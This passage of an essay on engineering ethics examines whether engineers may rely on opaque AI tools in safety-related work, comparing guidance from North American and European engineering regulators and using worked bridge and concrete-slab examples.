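# Why AI transparency and explainability matter when engineering work affects public safety, health and welfare

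## The duty to protect the public, and what it means to understand an AI system

In engineering ethics, the paramount duty is to put the safety, health and welfare of the public before every other obligation. Engineers have long applied this duty to bridges, boilers and water supplies, and must now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). Firms use AI to draft reports, optimise designs, spot defects in photographs and predict when equipment will fail, and manufacturers build it into vehicles and medical devices. Many of these systems produce outputs without any explanation that a person could follow. Engineers, regulators and computer scientists disagree about whether anyone should rely on such a system where lives are at stake, and about what a person would need to know before doing so.

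### The paramount duty

The duty to protect the public is younger than the engineering profession. In 1877 Gabriel Leverich, secretary of the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), proposed a resolution declaring it unprofessional for engineers to continue work after their employers overruled them "in matters involving serious risk to property and life". According to Hoke (2007), the society's general counsel, the board rejected it because its members saw professional conduct as a matter of personal honour and thought such an instruction needless at best and insulting at worst. ASCE's first code, of 1914, had six rules, all about clients and fellow engineers. It barred members from undercutting a colleague's fee or advertising in boastful language, but did not mention the public. The society did not adopt an express duty to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public"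 until 1976.

Scandal contributed to the change. A committee put the new wording to ASCE's board in April 1975, after Vice President Spiro Agnew had resigned over a grand jury investigation into kickbacks on an engineering contract, and ASCE (2011) describes engineers clamouring for a stronger code. Almost all the American engineering societies made the same change in those years. Until then they had committed themselves to "due regard" or "proper regard" for the public, according to the encyclopedia entry *Engineering Ethics*. An engineer can give public safety due regard and still conclude that the client's budget outweighs it in a particular case, which the newer wording rules out. ASCE went further in 2020 and ranked the groups to whom its members owe duties: society first, then the natural and built environment, the profession, clients and employers, and peers. Under ASCE's *Code of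 Ethics*, protecting the public also overrides the other duties to society.

Engineers owe their first obligation to the public, whereas lawyers and physicians owe theirs to the client or patient, as Schwartz (2017) points out in *Engineering Society Codes of Ethics*. Engineers do owe clients and employers loyal service, usually as a "faithful agent or trustee", and they keep clients' secrets. But if a secret endangers the public, the engineer must tell the appropriate authorities despite any confidentiality agreement. One reason for the difference is consent. A client chooses the engineer, negotiates the terms and can accept a risk to his own money, but the people who walk across a bridge have done none of this. A client who agrees in the contract that an AI tool may size the beams does not consent on their behalf.

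The duty puts the public first but does not specify what an engineer must know to honour it. Related rules partly fill this gap. ASCE members may give professional opinions only when these are based on "adequate knowledge and honest conviction", and they must consider the limitations of emerging technologies, a clause that ASCE (2020) connects with the advance of AI. The World Federation of Engineering Organizations (WFEO) released its *Model Code of Ethics* in 2023 as a template for national bodies to adapt. It goes a little further, stating that clients and others who question an engineer's reasoning may expect the engineer to be willing and able to explain it. An engineer could meet that expectation by understanding the tool that produced a result, or by understanding the result well enough to defend it without the tool. The codes do not specify which is required, and much of the argument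 about AI is over this question.

### Seals, responsible charge and the force of a rule

Licensing law assigns the duty to a named person. A licensed engineer in the United States signs and seals the drawings, specifications and reports that go to clients or public authorities, and so takes personal responsibility for them. Engineers may seal only work that was in their responsible charge, meaning that they actively directed and controlled it from start to finish. Under the Alabama Administrative Code, responsible charge includes legal responsibility for the work, and the engineer must have made the decisions on technical matters of policy and design. Reviewing finished drawings is not enough, according to *Responsible Charge* (2017), a position statement of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), because an engineer who took no part in developing the design was not in charge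 of it. North Carolina's licensing board (NCBELS) rewrote its rule in 2024, and its *Responsible Charge Rule Amendment Article* (2024) explains that the engineer must have full professional knowledge of the work as well as control over it.

Such rules work well for human subordinates, because a supervising engineer can ask a junior colleague about an assumption while the design is still in progress. They work less well for an AI tool that returns a complete layout in a minute, since the engineer may see nothing between the request and the result.

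The rules that govern engineers also differ in force. A voluntary society's code of ethics binds its members. Some codes are purely aspirational, Schwartz notes, while others carry penalties as heavy as expulsion. A law binds everyone in its scope, and an engineer who breaks licensing law can lose the right to practise along with the licence. Where a code and the law conflict, the law takes precedence, even when the society believes its own rule protects the public. NSPE once banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead engineers to compromise safety. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978, leaving such safety concerns to lawful standards and regulation, and the society deleted the ban, as NSPE (2026) relates.

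Practice guidance is a third kind of document, in which a regulator or society explains how a code applies to a particular kind of work. Its force depends on who issues it and on the surrounding law. For example, Engineers and Geoscientists BC, which regulates engineers in British Columbia, published *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* in 2024. Engineers registered there must follow the regulator's code and bylaws, which already require a documented risk assessment for all professional work, and the advisory describes how to meet those requirements when using AI. Regulators in other provinces may have different bylaws. Ontario's regulator adopted the text as a guideline and told its engineers to read it alongside Ontario's own statutes and code.

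### Two ways AI enters the work

An engineer may use AI as a tool to help produce a design, a calculation or a report. The output goes through the engineer before it affects anyone, and the engineer can compare it with a hand calculation, a building code or past projects. Once a bridge is built, for example, the AI that helped design it has no further part in it.

AI may also be built into the structures and products the public depends on. For example, it may trigger a bridge monitor's alarm, detect pedestrians ahead of a vehicle, or interpret heart rhythms in a medical device. These systems produce outputs for years, often with no engineer present, and nobody can check each output before it takes effect. Most of the evidence that they are safe therefore has to exist before they go into service. An engineer's seal is also less often available as a safeguard, because many American states let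 manufacturers' engineers work without a licence. The British Columbia advisory covers professionals' use of other companies' AI tools, but not the development of AI.

Some uses of AI fall between tool and component. A firm might use AI to grade forty thousand photographs of culverts for signs of decay. The AI is meant as a tool, but no engineer will look at every photograph, and a missed defect may affect the public much as a component's failure would. Engineers and Geoscientists BC therefore asks its members whether they can verify an output in full before anyone acts on it.

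### Transparency, explainability and interpretability

People often use transparency, explainability and interpretability as synonyms. The British Columbia regulator adopted the definitions of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), transparency is the extent to which "information about an AI system and its outputs is available" to the people who interact with it. Explainability means "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation", or an account of how the system works inside. Interpretability concerns "the meaning of AI systems' output", given what the designers built the system to do. In NIST's shorthand, transparency is about what happened in the system, explainability is about how it made a decision, and interpretability is about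 why it made that decision and what the decision means to the user. NIST is revising the framework, so the wording may change. In *Trustworthy AI*, Tabassi presented the definitions of explainability and interpretability to a congressional subcommittee in 2022 and described both as ways for users and operators to understand what an AI system decides or predicts.

Suppose a town fits vibration sensors to a steel footbridge, and an AI monitor reports a damage score of 0.82 and an amber warning. If the system is transparent, the town's engineer can find out which bridges the maker used to train it, which version is running, how often it raised false alarms in trials and which sensor readings went in. If it is explainable, she can learn how it turns readings into a score. In this case, it estimates the bridge's natural frequency (the rate at which the bridge vibrates once set moving) and bases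 the score on how far this is from the expected frequency. If it is interpretable, she can tell what the results mean. The 0.82 might be a probability of damage or a ranking against the past year's readings, and amber might mean that the bridge needs an inspection this month or that it should close tonight. A system can have one of these properties without the others, since the maker might publish every training record without making clear what amber means.

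Computer scientists usually call a model interpretable if it is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation, such as a short formula or a list of rules. This describes how the model is built, whereas NIST uses "interpretability" to describe the meaning of an output. A neural network containing millions of numbers could therefore produce an output that is clear in NIST's sense without being an interpretable model.

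### Why a system may be opaque

An opaque model, or black box, is one in which people cannot follow how the input leads to the output. In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, when a company or government keeps the workings to itself. The second is the user's lack of training, since reading code and statistical models is a specialist skill. The third is the complexity of the model itself, which can combine so many quantities in so many ways that even an expert with full access cannot give reasons for the output. Burrell examined a neural network that recognises handwritten digits and found that it did not divide the task into parts a person would recognise, such as a horizontal bar or a closed oval.

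The remedy depends on why the engineer can't understand the system. A contract or a regulator can force a company to disclose what it keeps secret, and a course or a specialist colleague can make up for missing training. These remedies don't help much when the obstacle is the system's complexity. In that case, the engineer can look for a simpler model or ask for an after-the-fact explanation, which a separate method or the model itself produces once the output exists. However, that explanation may not accurately reflect how the system works.

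Engineers have worked with the first two kinds for decades. Few users of commercial structural analysis software have read its code, but the program solves published equations of mechanics, and an engineer can test it on a textbook problem or against a hand calculation, as British Columbia's guide to documented checks recommends for design software. A neural network trained on examples is usually not based on such equations. Engineers and Geoscientists BC also warns that a small change in the input to an AI system may cause an unexpectedly large change in the output. If so, a good result on one test problem is weaker evidence that the next result will be correct.

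### Four things an engineer may understand

An engineer can "understand" an AI system in at least four senses, which differ widely in the footbridge example. First, she may know how the tool works in general. A bridge's natural frequency *f* depends on its stiffness *k* and mass *m*, roughly as *f* = (1/2π)√(*k*/*m*). Damage that reduces stiffness therefore lowers the frequency, and the monitor checks for that drop.

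She may also know why the monitor gave this output. The bridge's expected frequency was 4.00 hertz, but the monitor measured 3.88, which is 3 per cent lower. Stiffness varies with the square of the frequency, so if the mass has not changed, the bridge has lost about 6 per cent of its stiffness. A crack or a loosened connection could cause this.

Knowing where the tool fails is a separate kind of understanding. Extra mass lowers the frequency too. If new paving made the bridge about 6 per cent heavier, the frequency would fall by the same 3 per cent even though the structure was sound, and a model trained without examples of repaved bridges could well report damage. An engineer who knows the formula might foresee this error, but with a more complex model she would probably learn of it only from tests or a false alarm.

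Finally, she may know whether the output is right. She can place a known weight on the deck, measure how far it sags, and compare the result with the measurement from the day the bridge opened. The extra sag under that weight depends on stiffness and not on mass, so the measurement shows whether the bridge as a whole has lost stiffness. This is an independent check, meaning it does not rely on the tool, and she could do it without knowing anything about the model.

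If the engineer knew only how the system works and why it gave the warning, she could explain the warning correctly and still close a sound bridge. If she knew only that this morning's reading was right, she would know little about tomorrow's. That is tolerable with a design tool, whose results she can check one at a time, but poor with a monitor that runs all night. Engineers and Geoscientists BC tells its members not to rely on AI in work with safety risks unless they understand the processes and reasoning behind the output, which requires knowing how the system works and why it produced that output. Elsewhere in the same advisory, it asks whether they can validate the results, which is closer to knowing where the tool fails and whether it is right.

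The dispute over AI in safety-related engineering is largely about which of these kinds of knowledge protects the public and who must have it. Some hold that engineers should rely on AI only if they themselves understand how it works and why it produced the output they are using. Others reply that proven reliability protects people better than an explanation does, and that engineers have always trusted well-tested things they could not fully explain. A third group would rely on an accountable engineer who checks the work independently and takes responsibility for it, whatever tool produced it. Still others think the understanding should rest with makers, certifiers and regulators, who can get access to a system and time to study it that ordinary users will never have.

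## What professional codes and regulators ask of engineers who use AI

Since 2024, engineering societies and regulators in North America and Europe have published documents on the use of AI. They mostly explain how engineers' existing duties, such as protecting the public and controlling the work they seal, apply when an AI tool does part of the job. Nearly all of these bodies expect the engineer to check the tool's output and take responsibility for it, but they disagree about whether she must also understand how the tool produced it. The disagreement matters most for large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, because even experts can rarely follow how an LLM arrives at a given answer.

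### From general duties to demands on AI tools

After licensed engineers and surveyors sent the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors numerous questions about AI, the board concluded that it needed no new rule. Its *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) applies the existing rules to AI. Engineers are responsible for whatever they sign and seal, so they should review an AI tool's output to make sure it is complete, accurate and consistent with accepted engineering principles. They may practise only where they are competent, so they should not use AI on a project they lack the education or experience to handle. They must keep clients' information confidential, so they should find out how the software stores and uses the data they enter.

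Suppose an engineer uses an AI tool to design a retaining wall beside a school playground. Her duty to protect the public obliges her to ask what would happen if the design were wrong. In British Columbia she must do this in writing, and Engineers and Geoscientists BC expects her to identify the hazards, the severity and likelihood of the consequences, and the overall level of risk. The regulator also asks whether the supplier has validated the AI and whether she can see the results. It asks whether she can validate the tool for this use, how often she must do so, and who is qualified to do it. A tool may be trustworthy in one application and not in another, so a good record on walls in dry sand would not show that it is reliable for a wall in wet clay.

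The duty of competence covers both the subject and the tool. The Texas rule concerns the subject, and would stop a traffic engineer from using AI to design a wall she could not design herself. Alberta's regulator, APEGA, focuses more on the tool. Its *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) says professionals should not use AI in their practice if they lack the training or experience to understand its risks and limitations and the validity of its results. This would stop a specialist in retaining walls from trusting software that is new to her, roughly the situation in NSPE's ethics Case 24-2. British Columbia's regulator covers both subject and tool by asking whether the engineer could have produced the same result by conventional methods.

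Honesty matters because engineers must base their professional opinions on adequate knowledge. If the engineer's report about the wall gives a strength for the soil, she needs some basis for that figure other than the AI tool's output. LLMs sometimes produce plausible but false statements, known as hallucinations, and Engineers and Geoscientists BC warns its members that they can face professional consequences for work that contains them. Honesty also applies to what the engineer tells her client about how she did the work.

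North Carolina's licensing board has set out the requirements for sealed work in the most detail. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) apply the board's rule on responsible charge to AI. An engineer who uses AI must therefore be able to change or reject the work while it is in progress and answer questions about the engineering decisions. She may give the AI only data she has verified. She must also be "capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program".

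For the retaining wall, she could meet this last demand by calculating the pressure of the soil and checking by hand that the wall will not slide or overturn. The demand is harder to meet if the AI searched through ten thousand possible layouts and returned the cheapest, because she could confirm that the chosen layout is strong enough but could not repeat the search by hand. The guidelines do not specify whether reproducing the output means arriving at the same layout, which would rule out much of what makes such tools useful, or confirming that the layout is adequate, which is close to an ordinary independent check, though the board also wants engineers to ensure that they can fully understand and replicate the results.

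Clause 1h of ASCE's code requires members to consider the "capabilities, limitations, and implications" of the technologies they use. Hoke (2025) reads this as an obligation to investigate AI tools, not merely to be cautious about them. Her example is Watson for Oncology, a system IBM sold to help doctors choose cancer treatments. Because real patient records were messy and incomplete, its developers increasingly trained it on invented cases, using the recommendations of a few doctors at one American hospital. In a test on a hypothetical patient with a history of severe bleeding, it recommended a drug that can cause severe bleeding. Its advice was also poorly suited to countries with different drugs and treatment rules.

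A hospital abroad could have foreseen that last problem by learning where the training cases came from, without following any of the system's calculations. Knowing where the tool fails would have helped most. Hoke found no reports of harm to patients, and she credits the doctors, who weighed the system's advice against their own judgment.

### Whether the engineer must understand the system's reasoning

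Of these bodies, only Engineers and Geoscientists BC clearly makes understanding the system's reasoning a condition of using AI in safety-related work. In a November 2024 advisory, it wrote that members "should not", rather than "must not", use or rely on AI outputs for projects with safety or environmental risks unless they understand "the underlying processes and reasoning" behind those outputs. It did not specify how much understanding is enough. Ontario's regulator adopted the advisory as a guideline in November 2025.

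On a lenient reading, an engineer might satisfy the rule by knowing in general how the technology works. The advisory explains that an LLM predicts the next word from the words before it, using patterns in its training data. But this is true of both correct answers and hallucinations, so knowing it doesn't help the engineer tell them apart. On a strict reading, the engineer must know why the system gave a particular output. Almost nobody can know this about an LLM, so the rule would keep LLMs out of safety-related projects altogether. That seems too broad, since elsewhere in the advisory the regulator accepts that engineers may use AI to improve the grammar of a report, and does not exclude reports about dams or bridges. The regulator probably had in mind outputs that affect the engineering, although the rule as written applies to whole projects.

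Newfoundland and Labrador's regulator, PEGNL, took a different approach in May 2026. Its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) accepts that engineers cannot inspect the internal logic of some tools, including most of those based on LLMs. It does not forbid these tools, even for safety-related work, but expects stricter professional oversight and an independent review of the output before anyone relies on it. PEGNL lists the British Columbia advisory among its resources, so it presumably knew of the stricter rule and chose not to copy it.

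PEGNL still requires engineers to know the tool's limitations and to understand the principles and assumptions behind any software they use. Engineers and Geoscientists BC wants its members to know how the system works and why it produced a particular output. When a tool cannot be inspected, however, PEGNL accepts that engineers may instead know where it fails and check by other means whether the output is right.

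The two rules may differ less in practice than they appear to. Suppose an engineer asks an LLM to extract soil strengths from two hundred pages of borehole records, then checks every figure against the original page. In Newfoundland, PEGNL would accept this. In British Columbia, she could argue that she relied on her own check, not on the AI, although the regulator's words "use or rely on" make that argument harder. If she checks only twenty of the figures, she relies on the AI for the rest. PEGNL would then ask whether checking twenty was enough, while in British Columbia, on the strict reading, she should not have used the figures at all, however large the sample.

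Most of the other bodies take a position closer to PEGNL's. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are the licensing boards of the American states and territories, adopted a position statement on AI at its annual meeting in August 2025 (NCEES, *Licensure Exchange*, 2025). The statement, published in the *Manual of Policy and Position Statements* (NCEES, 2025), requires engineers to understand what AI can and cannot do and to independently check that its outputs are accurate before using them. It does not require them to know how the system produced an output.

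APEGA tells engineers to treat AI results like results from software, calculators or lookup tables, which means confirming that they are accurate and appropriate. Few engineers could describe the circuits in a calculator, and on this view they have no more need to explain an AI model. However, a lookup table gives the same entry every time, so an engineer who has checked it once can trust it afterwards. Engineers and Geoscientists BC points out that some AI systems give different answers to the same question. Checking one answer is then weaker evidence about the next, so meeting APEGA's standard of diligence will take more work with AI.

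Cortis, Edman and colleagues wrote *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI* in 2026 for Engineers Europe, a federation of national engineering bodies. They say engineers should approve only work that they "understand sufficiently" and can justify from established principles, evidence and standards. The designer of the retaining wall could meet this test by calculating the soil pressure herself, whichever program proposed the dimensions. She should also have a working understanding of how AI tools operate, but the note does not require her to trace how a tool gets from input to output.

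*Policy Statement 573*, which the board of the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) adopted on 18 July 2024, holds that civil engineers must keep responsibility for their projects and for public safety, because AI cannot be held accountable or replace an engineer's training, experience and judgment. The statement does not mention explainability, checks, records or disclosure. It does not address whether an engineer may use an opaque model, but it makes the engineer responsible for the result.

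Engineers Canada's 2026 national position statement, *Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning, and Data Science*, is more specific because it gives engineers an ethical responsibility to verify what their tools produce. It also considers artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI able to do engineering without human help. Engineers Canada holds that nobody could rely on such a system, because a licensed human must undertake all engineering work. This objection would apply even if the system made fewer mistakes than any engineer and explained every decision perfectly.

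### What counts as a check

In British Columbia, engineers must document their checks. When they test ordinary design software, they must keep a log of who did the test, when, and what they had to correct. For AI, the advisory suggests that an engineer may also need to:

- note the make and version of the tool
- run a range of test cases through it and note the results
- record the input data and outputs that she used for validation
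- consider validating the output each time she uses the tool, if it changes as it learns.

The designer of the retaining wall might test the tool on fifteen walls whose correct dimensions she already knows, in different soils and at different heights. If it does well on thirteen and badly on the two in soft clay, she has some evidence that it is unreliable in soft clay. Recording the tool's version matters because her test results may no longer apply after an update.

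The regulator distinguishes static AI, which its makers lock before release, from dynamic AI, which keeps learning in use. It describes static AI as giving identical outputs for identical inputs. Many commercial chatbots do not, even though their models are fixed before release, because the software picks words partly at random. An engineer using one would be wise to check each output, as the regulator suggests for dynamic AI.

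A supervising engineer who takes responsibility for a design must apply the same standard of care to a junior engineer's use of AI as to her own, so she needs to find out whether he used it. A separate engineer must independently review any work that the risk assessment shows to be high-risk. The regulator wants that assessment to include the risks of AI, so using AI could itself make an independent review compulsory.

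PEGNL's minimum checks resemble those in British Columbia. Engineers must test a tool on problems with known answers, check how much its output changes when the input changes, look for conditions in which it performs badly, and record what they did. PEGNL also lists compliance with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Engineers and Geoscientists BC says only that firms may find the standard useful. Small firms may find compliance burdensome.

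The evidence an engineer must be able to provide afterwards depends on the type of tool. If a firm built its own model, for example by training one on its photographs of culverts, PEGNL expects the firm to show where the data came from, how it selected and checked the data, how it checked the outputs, and how a qualified professional reviewed and applied the results.

The firm could not do this for a commercial LLM, because developers rarely disclose their training data. PEGNL therefore accepts other evidence. The engineer must show that the tool suited the task and came from a reputable provider that has published the tool's limitations and known biases. If the tool retrieves documents for the model to use in its answer (retrieval-augmented generation), she must document those sources and assess their quality. She must also review the output more closely to make up for what she cannot learn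 about the model.

Of these substitutes, the closer review has to provide most of the protection, because a provider's reputation and public commitments reveal little about whether its chatbot can size a retaining wall. PEGNL does not specify how close that review must be. It requires engineers to verify AI-generated designs and calculations independently, "using traditional methods or professional judgment". Because of the "or", an engineer who read through an AI's calculation and judged it sound, without doing any calculation of her own, could claim to have complied. PEGNL's own example of good practice is more demanding. In it, the engineer manually verifies an AI-optimised structure against codes and practice standards.

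Cortis and colleagues match the checks to the risk. A basic review is enough when an engineer uses AI to format text or improve its clarity. When AI drafts a technical summary or supports a preliminary analysis, a competent engineer should compare the output with known data, calculations or standards. When AI influences design decisions, safety-critical elements or formal approval, they call for formal verification and validation, a clear trail back to the source data and assumptions, and independent review. Verification here means checking that the output is correct, such as that a wall design has no arithmetical errors, and validation means confirming that it suits its purpose, such as that the design is right for the site.

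### Records and disclosure

Record-keeping rules help a regulator or another engineer reconstruct what happened if something goes wrong. In British Columbia, an engineer who uses AI to tidy the wording of a report and then reviews the changes may not need to document that use. If AI generates results or makes design decisions, she must document its use as fully as if she had done the calculations herself, and keep the records for at least ten years after the project ends. PEGNL requires records that an auditor could follow, covering the tool and its version, what it contributed, and how the engineer validated the output. North Carolina's board also asks for records of data inputs and processing methods, which the engineer can use to show that she was in responsible charge.

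NCEES asks for clear documentation of the methods, data sources and assumptions behind AI-generated results. With a closed LLM, an engineer can record her prompts and the model's answers, but she usually cannot find out which training data or assumptions shaped those answers. If she checks an answer with her own calculation, she can document the method and assumptions of that calculation.

The bodies differ more over disclosure. Engineers and Geoscientists BC does not explicitly require engineers to tell clients they used AI, but it asks them to consider sharing the risks with clients and reminds them that a contract or law may require disclosure. APEGA's notice quotes an older guideline under which engineers should advise employers and clients about emerging technologies. PEGNL, the most demanding, requires members to inform clients when AI influences a project's outcome, timeline or cost,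 so that the client can give informed consent. Members must also disclose AI use to regulators and other affected parties where it materially influences the work.

PEGNL also requires every report that involved AI to include proof of reliability, with references to the tools used and the steps taken to verify them. Read literally, this would apply even to a report in which AI only corrected the spelling. The regulator says it wants reviewers, clients, regulators and the public to be able to assess the basis for an engineer's conclusions. This goes beyond client consent, and would allow an outside engineer to find a mistake the client would miss.

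### How the documents compare

The table summarises the duties in each document for engineers who use AI. "Not mentioned" applies only to that document, and an engineer may still have the same duty under another rule.

| Document | Understand the system's reasoning? | Verify the output? | Keep records? | Tell the client? | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCE code, clause 1h (2020) | No, but consider capabilities and limitations | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Binds ASCE members |
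| ASCE Policy Statement 573 (July 2024) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned; the engineer stays responsible | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Society's position |
| Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors opinion (November 2024) | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Explains binding rules |
| Engineers and Geoscientists BC advisory (November 2024; Ontario guideline, November 2025) | Yes, where there are safety or environmental risks | Yes, with documented checks | Yes, for at least ten years | No explicit rule; consider sharing risks | Guidance on meeting binding bylaws; Ontario's own law applies there |
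| North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors guidelines (July 2025) | Understand the results and be able to reproduce them without AI | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | Guidelines based on binding rules |
| APEGA notice (July 2025) | No, but understand risks and limitations | Yes | Not mentioned | Advise clients on emerging technologies | General advice; the practice standards it cites are binding |
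| NCEES position statement (August 2025) | No, but understand capabilities and limitations | Yes, by independent checks | Yes | Not mentioned | None in a state unless its board or law adopts it |
| Engineers Canada statement (2026) | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | National position; provinces and territories regulate |
| PEGNL guideline (May 2026) | Not for tools that cannot be inspected, but understand their limitations | Yes, with stricter review of such tools | Yes | Yes, where AI materially affects the work | Ignoring it could lead to discipline |
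| Cortis and colleagues, advice note (2026) | Understand the work and, broadly, how the tool operates | Yes, according to risk | Yes, especially where AI influences technical decisions | Not mentioned | Advice |

A document's force can depend on where an engineer works. NCEES asked its member boards to develop their own guidelines or rules on AI. In January, the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors shared the NCEES statement with engineers in the state for their "awareness and consideration" (*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying*, 2026). The board thought it prudent to do so because AI was increasingly being used across the country to produce plans and technical analyses, but it said Idaho had not adopted the statement into law or rule. An Idaho engineer who ignored the statement would not break any AI rule, but she could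 still break the rules on competence or sealed work.

Alberta also distinguishes binding standards from advice. Engineers must follow APEGA's practice standards, but APEGA issued its AI text in July 2025 as a practice notice, which gives general advice. In the notice, APEGA reminds engineers that a binding standard requires them to authenticate and validate any professional work product that includes an AI result. PEGNL gives its guidelines more weight. They describe what it normally expects of a reasonable and prudent engineer, and members who do not follow them could face discipline.

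### Engineers who build AI

These documents mainly concern engineers who use AI, but APEGA also requires licensed professionals to authenticate and validate any AI products they develop in their practice. Engineers Canada holds that the provincial and territorial regulators oversee engineers who develop AI tools. Many people who build AI have no engineering licence, but NSPE wants them to meet the standards of licensure where their systems directly affect public safety.

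Some AI developers belong to professional societies with relevant codes. Members of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) agree to hold public safety paramount and to promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public. They also agree to improve people's understanding of what new technologies, including intelligent systems, can do and how they affect society. The 2018 code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computing professionals, calls for extraordinary care in identifying and reducing the risks of machine learning systems. If developers cannot reliably predict a system's future risks, they should reassess them frequently as the system evolves in use, or not deploy it. The ACM also expects its members to disclose a system's capabilities, limitations and potential problems to the appropriate parties. An engineer who later has to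 judge whether the system suits a bridge or a water plant would need this information.

### Enforcement

As of October 2026, there is no widely reported case of a regulator disciplining an engineer over the use of AI, although a decision by a small board could easily have gone unnoticed. Lawyers, however, have been disciplined. *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order Involving Hallucinated Cites* (Nikolaidis, 2026) reports that the US patent office publicly reprimanded a California patent attorney in August 2026 for submitting a chart with AI-invented citations to the official record of a disputed patent. Two months earlier, a federal appeals court had suspended another attorney for six months for submitting a brief with AI hallucinations and making false statements about his use of AI. In *Matter of Mike Singh SETHI, Attorney* (2026), the Board of Immigration Appeals suspended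 him from practice before the immigration authorities for the same period.

The contrast may exist partly because legal errors of this kind are easier to discover. A judge or an opposing lawyer can look up a citation and find that it does not exist. A generous safety margin may hide a poor assumption in a structural calculation for years. Even if the structure fails, investigators may not learn that the assumption came from an AI tool unless the engineer kept records. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that engineers are using AI well.

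Regulators can act without a rule specific to AI. Castanet's *Court upholds discipline of B.C. engineer who approved faulty crane foundation* describes an engineer who sealed an inspection report recommending a construction crane's anchor stools for service. The stools, which hold the crane to its base, were not fit for service, and their weld repairs were unfinished. The engineer had relied on a video call and a later report in which two people who were not professional engineers vouched for the stools. A disciplinary panel found unprofessional conduct in 2024, and British Columbia's Supreme Court upheld the decision in February 2026. The case did not involve AI, but an engineer who sealed such a report relying on an image-recognition program would probably be in a similar position.

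Regulators are beginning to consider how they would judge complaints about engineers' use of AI. In NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026), Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's licensing board, argues that investigators should ask whether AI was the right tool, whether the engineer used it properly and under professional oversight, and whether the engineer accepted full responsibility for the output, not only whether the engineer used AI. She warns investigators to expect inconsistent guidance for now. PEGNL has already told its members that its complaints committee will consider the origin of the data or the checks on the vendor, the steps taken to verify the tool and its output, the professional oversight, and how openly the engineer reported the use of AI. PEGNL does not accept blaming the software as a defence.

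## The view that engineers should rely only on AI they understand

Some engineers and regulators hold that nobody should rely on an AI system in safety-related work without knowing how it works and why it produced a given output. Engineers and Geoscientists BC comes closest to making this a rule. Plevris and Hosamo (2025), in *Responsible AI in structural engineering*, also ask for explainability, along with validation and human oversight. Their framework is based partly on eight fictional cases, which illustrate problems engineers might meet but do not show how common those problems are.

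The argument for this view has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An engineer must prevent harm to the public that she could reasonably foresee.
2. To foresee how an output might fail, she must know why it holds and where it stops holding.
3. She cannot get this knowledge from an opaque model.
4. Therefore, if she relies on an opaque model in safety-related work, she breaches her duty to the public.

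### An invented example: shear in a thick slab

Suppose a firm trains a model to predict the shear strength of concrete slabs, the force at which a slab splits along a diagonal crack near its support. Every slab in the training data has the same concrete, the same proportion of steel and an effective depth of 200 mm. Effective depth is the distance from the compressed face of the slab to the steel bars near the opposite face. The model learns that these slabs resist 0.60 newtons per square millimetre of cross-section. An engineer then uses the model on a foundation slab with an effective depth of 900 mm.

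Deep slabs are weaker per unit area than shallow ones, partly because their cracks open wider and the rough faces of each crack grip one another less. The 2004 edition of Eurocode 2, the European standard for concrete structures, allows for this with a size factor:

*k* = 1 + √(200/*d*), with *k* no greater than 2

Here *d* is the effective depth in millimetres. At 200 mm *k* is 2.0, and at 900 mm it is about 1.47. Strength per unit area is proportional to *k* if nothing else changes, so the deep slab resists about 0.44 newtons per square millimetre. For each metre of width, the model predicts a strength of 540 kilonewtons, while Eurocode 2 gives about 397. The model overstates the strength by about 36 per cent and would pass a slab that has to carry 450 kilonewtons per metre. If the training figures already include the standard's safety factor of 1.5 on the concrete, the slab may well carry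 that load, but its safety margin would be about 1.3 instead of at least 1.5.

If the model is a formula, the engineer can read that strength equals 0.60 times the area and see that it has no correction for depth. If the model is opaque, she enters a depth of 900 mm and gets a plausible number. Testing the model on more of the firm's slabs would not reveal the missing correction, because they are all 200 mm deep.

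### Testing the premises

Most engineers would accept that they must prevent foreseeable harm. That has to include harm a competent engineer would have foreseen after reasonable enquiry, because otherwise an engineer could escape blame by learning nothing about her tools. Supporters of this view must then show that reasonable enquiry includes looking inside the model. That is plausible if an interpretable model would have done the job just as well, but less so if no such model existed.

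The claim that she must know *why* an output holds is too strong. Eurocode 2's shear formula is largely a fit to laboratory tests, and researchers still disagree about the mechanics behind it. Engineers can use it safely because they know which quantities it depends on and roughly what range of beams and slabs researchers tested. The model's maker could likewise have warned the engineer about the foundation slab by noting that every training slab was 200 mm deep. Such a note would be transparency in NIST's sense, and she would learn from it where the model stops being reliable without learning anything about its reasoning.

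Such a note would not reveal every fault, though. In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the most accurate was a neural network. On one set of patients, its AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as a higher risk than a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.) Another method was less accurate but produced rules that people could read, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

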